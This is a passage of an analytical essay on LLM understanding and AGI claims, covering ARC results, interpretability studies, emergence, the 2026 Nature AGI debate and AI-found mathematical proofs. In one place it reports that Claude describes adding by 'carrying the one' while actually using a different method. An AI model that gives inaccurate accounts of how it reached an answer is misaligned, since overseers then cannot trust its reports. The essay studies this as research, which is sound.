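Some of this drop is arithmetic, because a model with an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five about a third of the time. The researchers also ran the models mostly at low reasoning effort. They did not give the five tests to a proper sample of people, so nobody knows what a human score would be.

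They also report that models often contradicted their own correct rule. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test of the same puzzle, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. That number is bound to be low, because a wrong answer will usually conflict with a correct program. But it does rule out the defence that most of these errors came from consistently applying some other sensible rule.

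Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result in November in *ConceptARC at Scale*, using 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Two members of the team also worked on the Santa Fe studies, but most work elsewhere. They tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one of the ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and badly on those about counting (33%).

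A small network that the team trained from scratch fully solved 2% of the puzzles after three examples of each, and 58% after 24. Mitchell and Krakauer count needing little data as one mark of human understanding. All three studies found that a correct grid is poor evidence that a model has a general rule it can use reliably, but none found that models lack such rules altogether.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a newer and harder test, rose very quickly. The test puts a system in interactive environments where it has to act and learn from what happens. When it appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain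 Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz gives 79% on the standard setup for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

Cue words like those BERT relied on probably don't explain success in an unfamiliar interactive environment. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores also makes it risky to treat the PotARCin results as a limit on language models, since those results came from earlier models working at low effort. But the scores don't show whether the new models rely on the intended ideas. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the tests of rules on these models.

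### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

The second dispute is whether models form anything like concepts. Mitchell told Riley in March 2026 (*Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*) that making sense of the world and dealing with novelty requires something like a "world model", and that she did not think LLMs had that capacity yet. Evidence on this comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal computations produce a network's output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) brings together the main findings.

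As a network processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature, meaning a pattern of activity that corresponds to a particular thing or property, seems to be a direction in that space. The further the point lies in the direction for "furry", for example, the more strongly the network represents furriness. A network has many more features than a layer has numbers, so the directions overlap, and examining the numbers one by one reveals little. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list using a much larger set of units, only a few of which can be active at once. Many of these units match something that people recognise.

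Researchers at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. One became active when text in English or another language mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, or when a picture showed it. It reached its highest activity only for that bridge, so it was not simply a feature for bridges or landmarks.

The researchers then tested whether the feature affected the model's answers. When they asked the model about its physical form, it normally replied that it was an AI and had none. When they forced the feature to ten times its usual maximum, the model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its orange colour and its cables. This showed that the feature helped to cause what the model wrote, which a correlation alone could not have shown.

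That is good evidence that the model brings many descriptions of one thing together, which is part of what a concept does. Concepts as Mitchell and Krakauer describe them also include knowledge of causes, and the experiment did not test whether the model knew what would happen to the bridge if a cable snapped. Researchers disagree about how reliable sparse autoencoders are, since some of the features they produce may be statistical artefacts.

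Mondorf and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, produced similar activity even when they looked quite different. When a puzzle was compared with two others picked at random, one with the same operation and one with a different operation, its activity was closer to that of the same-operation puzzle in 73% of comparisons at the best layer, against 50% by chance. Grouping the puzzles by the concept they were meant to test gave 64.5% at that layer. The model had formed abstractions, but they matched the operations more closely than the designers' concepts. The team did not test the effect of changing this activity, so it is unclear whether the model used it to solve the puzzles.

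### The Othello experiment

The best-known evidence for a world model comes from a small network called Othello-GPT. Othello is a board game played on 64 squares. A player places a disc to trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can change many squares, so a list of moves does not directly show the current board. Researchers trained the network to predict the next move from such lists, without giving it the board or the rules. It still learned to produce legal moves, even after openings that the researchers had kept out of its training data.

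To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, small separate programs that predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. Simple probes for "black" and "white" failed, but more complex ones succeeded, with error rates as low as 1.7%. That result was still open to doubt, because the network itself may not use information that only a complex probe can extract. A second team then found that simple probes worked almost perfectly when they classified squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

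Both teams also changed the internal record, for example by flipping a disc from black to white. The network then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal on the real one, so it was using the record to choose its moves.

Other researchers have objected that the apparent model of the board is a bag of heuristics. They found many narrow rules inside the network, including one that updated the network's record of certain squares only when a player moved to A4 and particular neighbouring squares were occupied. Some units tracked how late it was in the game and made moves common at that stage more likely. Near the end of a game, the network also seemed to rely less on its record of the board.

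The objection is right about how the network builds its record, but the evidence that the record exists and affects the moves still stands. The objection is stronger against the claim that the network understands Othello in Mitchell and Krakauer's sense, because they associate human understanding with compact models, and a large collection of special rules is far from compact.

Othello-GPT had only lists of moves, much as Bender and Koller's octopus had only messages, and it reconstructed the board. But a list of Othello moves contains everything needed to work out the board, whereas ordinary text leaves out much of the situation it describes. The result makes Krakauer's statement that GPT-4 has no physics model harder to accept without measurements, but it is not evidence that GPT-4 has one.

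### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the assumption that understanding is a grasp of connections. They distinguish three tiers, and in support of the first they cite Mitchell and Krakauer's claim that concepts are the units of human understanding:

- **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can keep track of changes, as Othello-GPT did.
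- **Principled understanding** replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that produces them.

Their main example of a principle is a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition the count returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to get nearly all new sums right.

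The researchers found that the network had turned each number n into an angle, 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number. It added the angles of a and b with standard formulas such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then in effect scored every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is highest when c is correct. With only one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network combined five values. Only the correct answer scored high on all five.

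This network replaced memorised facts with a short general method, much as Newton's account of gravity replaced a long description. But it handled only these sums. Full language models use messier methods. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 used several processes at once. One estimated the answer at roughly 92, and another calculated that it ended in 5.

Beckmann and Queloz call LLMs a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which sound methods operate alongside memorised text and crude shortcuts. The shortcuts sometimes override the sound methods. For example, researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form of arguments correctly, but the models were still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, because other mechanisms responded to the content and outweighed the circuit.

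These findings make it hard to maintain that language models contain only counts of which words go together. A sceptic can still deny that the better mechanisms produced any particular answer, and a good test score will not settle that. A sceptic can also deny that features are concepts in Mitchell and Krakauer's full sense, since Beckmann and Queloz's first tier requires only a way of recognising something, not knowledge of causes. Anyone who thinks that understanding a tickle means connecting the word to a sensation would not be persuaded by a "tickle" feature in a model, even if it reliably controlled what the model wrote.

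## How the paper was received and what it implies for claims of general intelligence

Mitchell and Krakauer suggested that understanding might come in distinct modes, but gave no rule for telling a new mode from skill without understanding. Several writers have since tried to supply such a rule, not all of them keeping the idea of modes.

### One definition for people and machines

In *Understanding Understanding*, the computer scientists Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024) recommend Mitchell and Krakauer's paper as a comprehensive survey, but note that it neither defines understanding nor explains how to evaluate it. Leyton-Brown and Shoham define understanding using only an agent's answers to questions.

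People always understand something in particular, such as arithmetic, magnetism or Buddhism. Leyton-Brown and Shoham treat a subject as a set of questions, each with some probability of coming up, and a rule S that scores every answer from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". An agent understands the subject if it meets two conditions for a randomly drawn question q:

- Its average score is high enough: E[S(q, ans(q))] ≥ PG, where PG is a passing grade such as 0.7.
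- It almost never gives a ridiculous answer: P(S(q, ans(q)) = 0) ≤ RID, where RID is a tiny threshold such as 0.001.

The agent may get some questions wrong. "I don't know" can score well on a hard question, such as whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science, but it is a terrible answer to 1 + 1.

Avoiding ridiculous answers is the harder condition. To have a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without one, an agent can give a ridiculous answer to only about one question in 2,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, a tester would have to ask nearly 6,000 random questions and get no ridiculous answers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham hope to shorten the test by asking for explanations, because they think anyone who can explain an answer could also answer many similar questions.

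Leyton-Brown and Shoham's framework replaces the proposal that there are different modes of understanding with a single definition for people and machines, who differ only in which subjects they understand. A system that met the definition by using enormous numbers of correlations would count as understanding. Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that LLMs failed outside narrow subjects such as capital cities, but their conclusion applies to the models of 2024.

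### Many mechanisms behind one answer

It is risky to judge whether a language model understands a concept by how well it explains it. When researchers asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, it correctly explained which lines have to rhyme. It then completed an ABAB poem by pairing "out" with "soft" where the scheme required a rhyme. When they asked whether those two words rhyme, it correctly said no.

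Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, use this case to develop their earlier work on tiers of understanding. They compare an LLM to a jury whose members change every day. Each new panel reads the notes on the table and adds its own. Some jurors are experts and others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, and the last panel has to deliver a single verdict. Queloz and Beckmann use the term polyphony for the way many mechanisms of uneven reliability contribute to each word a model produces.

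A person who can explain a method can usually also apply it and spot mistakes in it, so a teacher who sees one of these abilities can reasonably expect the others. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this inference is risky with an LLM, because separate mechanisms may support each ability. When asked how it added 36 and 59, for instance, Claude describes carrying the one, but it does not use that method to get the answer.

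Failures are hard to interpret too. One team trained a small model on Manhattan taxi routes. Nearly all its turns were legal, but its routes implied streets that could not exist, and the team concluded that it had not recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map in the network's internal activity. The model was losing track of its position on that map during long or diverted journeys.

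Queloz and Beckmann therefore define understanding by what happens inside the model. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal structure that mirrors the relevant parts of the subject, that the case activates correctly and that controls the output. In one experiment, researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain to Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked which other symptom to check. It suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found that the description had activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that they had not mentioned. Those features had then activated features for other symptoms of the condition. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested checking for loss of appetite instead, which fitted its second-choice diagnosis.

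This is the most useful development of the idea of modes so far, although Queloz and Beckmann do not cite the 2023 paper. They call polyphony a distinct form of understanding and specify what researchers would have to find inside a model to confirm or reject it. Their contrast with people may be too sharp, since they cite research in which people who felt sure they understood a familiar mechanism could not explain it. The definition is also generous. A pocket calculator has sound circuitry for addition and always uses it correctly, without interference, so by the same standard it seems to understand addition.

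*Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal more loosely. Li and colleagues start from the theory that people build their understanding by interacting with the world through their bodies. They suggest that an LLM builds its own understanding from a different environment, its training text, and that it is a category error to demand that this match human understanding. Their main evidence is a study in which models rated how similar pairs of years were, from 1525 to 2524. Larger models adopted a reference point in time and judged distances from it on a roughly logarithmic scale, as people do. This is good evidence that models organise what they read, but odd support for a separate form of understanding, because the result was humanlike. Li and colleagues also don't explain what a system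 would have to lack to count as not understanding.

The idea that there is more than one kind of understanding predates Mitchell and Krakauer's paper. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) distinguished knowing how a language is structured, knowing what its words refer to and grasping what other people intend. They credited language models with the first kind and recommended asking to what extent, and in what way, a model understands. People have all three kinds, whereas Mitchell and Krakauer raised the possibility of kinds that people don't have.

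### "More is different" and "less is more"

Mitchell and Krakauer took up the related question of intelligence with the neuroscientist John Krakauer in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), which begins with the claim that LLMs have "emergent" abilities. AI researchers often use the word for skills that appear suddenly as models grow. In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters solved 1% of three-digit additions, one with 13 billion solved 8%, and one with 175 billion solved 80%.

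Krakauer and colleagues do not think a sudden jump is either necessary or sufficient. In physics, they write, a property is emergent if it allows a shorter description of a system that still predicts its behaviour. An engineer can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure without tracking any molecules. The physicist P. W. Anderson summed up this idea as "more is different". Krakauer and colleagues would speak of emergence when at least some of these conditions hold:

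1. **Scaling:** adding components produces a new organisation that has a simple description.
2. **Criticality:** the system changes abruptly, as water does when it freezes, and the new state calls for a new description.
3. **Compression:** the system forms compressed internal representations and works better by using them.
4. **Novel bases:** it discovers a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
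5. **Generalisation:** what it acquires on one task helps it with different ones.

LLMs are a difficult case because training adjusts every component individually. The training data may therefore have in effect programmed a new skill into the model, and researchers have to look inside to find out. Krakauer and colleagues consider Othello-GPT a possible example of compression, but they say there is only weak evidence that its record of the board causes its moves. That seems too harsh, since two teams changed the record and the moves changed with it.

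They then distinguish emergent capability from emergent *intelligence*, which is the use of such short descriptions to solve a broad range of problems efficiently, or "less is more". Their example is the inverse-square law, a simple idea that physicists have applied by analogy to gravity, electricity, sound and light. A calculator contains many efficient methods, but it cannot draw analogies between them or modify one to do something new, so nobody calls it intelligent. A gifted mathematician, they write, is not "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators" and is usually rather poor at calculation.

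Krakauer and colleagues find emergent intelligence "unproven" in LLMs for several reasons. Anthropic's researchers have found massive complexity behind even simple answers, the models use a great deal of energy, and developers train them to score well on benchmarks. People can also reorganise their thinking after a few words of instruction. In one experiment, humans and monkeys learned by trial and error to distinguish two sets of paired symbols, and their neurons came to represent the difference in a similar way. Humans could reach the same state within minutes if somebody explained the task. They write that nobody has demonstrated this in an LLM. Models do follow new rules that users state in a prompt, but this does not show that they reorganise internally.

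### Whether intelligence has to be economical

This argument combines three kinds of economy: learning from few examples, solving problems by short methods and using little energy. The case for short methods is the strongest, because a short rule that fits many known cases will probably fit new ones. Philosophers have long imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up its replies in a table of every possible conversation, and hardly anyone would call it intelligent. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, so any real machine that answers new questions well must have compressed what it learned. LLMs have some economy of method, but how much is enough for intelligence is a matter of judgement.

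Requiring intelligence to use little data and energy looks more like a choice of definition. A student who needed ten times as many lessons, or ten times as much food, to master a subject would be slow or expensive to teach, but we would not call the eventual mastery unintelligent.

There is now some evidence of short methods too. Queloz and Beckmann describe a circuit of 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, that adds ordinary numbers and also finds the month eight months after June. The model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14 and converts this back to February. It uses the same circuit for weekdays and hours. Krakauer and colleagues quote Henri Poincaré's remark that mathematics is "the art of giving the same name to different things". The circuit is a small example of this, though much narrower than the general use of analogy they have in mind.

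### The case that general intelligence has arrived

In March 2023, the month PNAS published the Perspective, Microsoft researchers released "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a report on early experiments with GPT-4. They argued that GPT-4's performance on many kinds of task showed the beginnings of AGI. Mitchell and Krakauer had used the same word with nearly opposite emphasis, writing of "limited sparks" of conceptual ability.

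By February 2026 some academics no longer thought the word "understanding" was needed to claim general intelligence. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that current LLMs are AGI by any reasonable standard. They informally define a system with general intelligence as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes their three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: basic literacy and conversation, expert work such as winning gold at a mathematics olympiad, and revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that leading models had reached the first two tiers, and that few people reach the third.

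They judge machines as we judge each other. People, they point out, judge whether others understand by their words and actions, without looking inside their heads. They answer objections the same way, and several of these answers appear in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*

| Objection | Answer |
|---|---|
| LLMs have no model of the world | Having one only requires the ability to predict what would happen if things were different |
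| LLMs need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |
| LLMs have no body | People would call an alien who spoke to us only by radio intelligent |
| LLMs make things up | People have false memories and biases |
| LLMs do not set their own goals | An oracle that speaks only when someone asks it a question could still be intelligent |

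The example of the chess master is a good reply to the demand that a system learn from little data. The reply about world models is weaker, because a system might answer some counterfactual questions by drawing on similar text. Mitchell and Krakauer also count the ability to answer such questions as a sign of understanding, but they think that in people it comes from having causal concepts.

Chen and colleagues consider a pocket calculator unintelligent because it can do only one kind of thing. Krakauer and colleagues agree that it is unintelligent, but their reason is that it cannot turn one method into another. The two groups would probably disagree about a machine made of thousands of excellent calculators, one for every intellectual task. Its breadth ought to satisfy Chen and colleagues, but Krakauer and colleagues would see it only as more capability.

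### Replies to the *Nature* comment

In the discussion at Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin describes inferring intelligence from behaviour as an inference to the best explanation, which must consider everything we know. We know that other people have brains like ours and that engineers built LLMs to produce text like ours, so it is not mere bias to draw different conclusions about people and LLMs from the same behaviour. Mitchell and Krakauer's warning about giving human tests to machines supports Maudlin. Their suggestion that understanding can take non-human forms supports Chen and colleagues, who also deny that intelligence has to follow the human design.

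In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that statistical text prediction is a sufficient explanation of what LLMs do, so we have no need to add intelligence to it. On this view, to establish AGI, one would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. No computer program could pass this test, however clever it was, because every program's behaviour follows from its mechanism. Queloz and Beckmann also point out that a purely mathematical description fits a model equally well whether its diagnosis is right or ludicrous, so a doctor could not use it to decide which diagnosis to trust.

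In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of another reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. The term originally implied reliable, flexible competence in new situations, and developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without that competence. In one comparison, LLMs and people often gave news sources the same ratings, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement and the models answered confidently. This objection is stronger than their economic evidence, such as a forecast that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, because such figures depend on how companies use AI as well as on what it can do.

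Part of the dispute is over words. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, criticises the comment by Chen and colleagues for sliding from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The philosopher Daniel Story points out at Daily Nous that they define intelligence by human tasks, then dismiss the need for a body as human-centred bias. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) traces their claim to functionalism, the theory that what matters about a mind is what it does, not what it is made of.

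Expert opinion was mostly against claims of general intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. However, that question was about only one route to AGI, and respondents answered it before the results of 2026.

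### Mathematics in 2026

The most dramatic of those results came in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list several in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier-Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September, and solutions to hundreds of other open questions in October. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. As recently as August, Howlett had reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem.

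Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day.

Mitchell and Krakauer predicted that people would keep the advantage where knowledge is limited and causes are strong. Mathematics is an imperfect test of that forecast, because theorems have reasons instead of causes and the models had a large literature to learn from. But nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone who relied on the forecast in 2023 would probably have expected people to find one first, so to that extent it has been a poor guide.

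One likely reason is that computers can check proofs. A system can try, fail and correct itself as many times as needed, much as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. The proof is a poor guide to problems where checking is slow or expensive, such as working out the cause of a new disease from a handful of patients. The forecast could still be right about those problems.

The proof does more damage to the argument of Quattrociocchi and colleagues. They had played down AI's earlier solutions to Erdős problems by saying that some such problems had stayed open because they were obscure, but the Riemann hypothesis is not obscure. The proof also weakens their claim that LLMs struggle with long chains of reasoning. They may still be right that the models mainly recombine existing techniques, but mathematicians will have to study the proof to find out. They also said that the models depend heavily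 on human help. Alpöge did work on the proof with Claude, but McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In mathematics, at least, there is now a case for placing models in the top tier, where Chen and colleagues did not place them in February.

The proof is long, and Cutts (2026) reports in *AI is turning math into a science* that the AI also produced a written draft of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge considered "slop" and did not publish. The proof's length gives some support to Krakauer and colleagues, who contrast doing "more with less" with doing "more with more", but it is weak evidence about how economical the ideas are, because a first proof is often longer than it needs to be. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a lecture that he gave before the Riemann proof and that McBurnett discusses, urged colleagues to spend more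 effort on digesting proofs, so that a result eventually gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". The comparison with calculators is also less convincing now, because there are far too many possible arguments of this length to try them all, so something must have led Claude towards the promising ones. It is not yet known whether that was a compact set of ideas or a huge collection of special tricks.

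McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying of the proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede argue that a real proof has to give people insight, and that AI's proofs do not. Their argument is about the purpose of mathematics, and the theorem is true whether or not they are right. Both remarks concern what people understand, so neither settles what Claude understood. The proof also doesn't change the arguments about grounding and bodily experience, because mathematics is probably the subject in which grounding and bodily experience matter least.

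Neither Mitchell nor Krakauer appears to have commented publicly on the Riemann proof. In August, Mitchell discussed earlier AI-assisted mathematics in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) and argued that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. Krakauer and Christopher Kempes published the essay *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026) in Nautilus on 19 November, the day before Alpöge's announcement. Its subtitle is a question about whether scientists have anything left to do, followed by the answer "More than ever".
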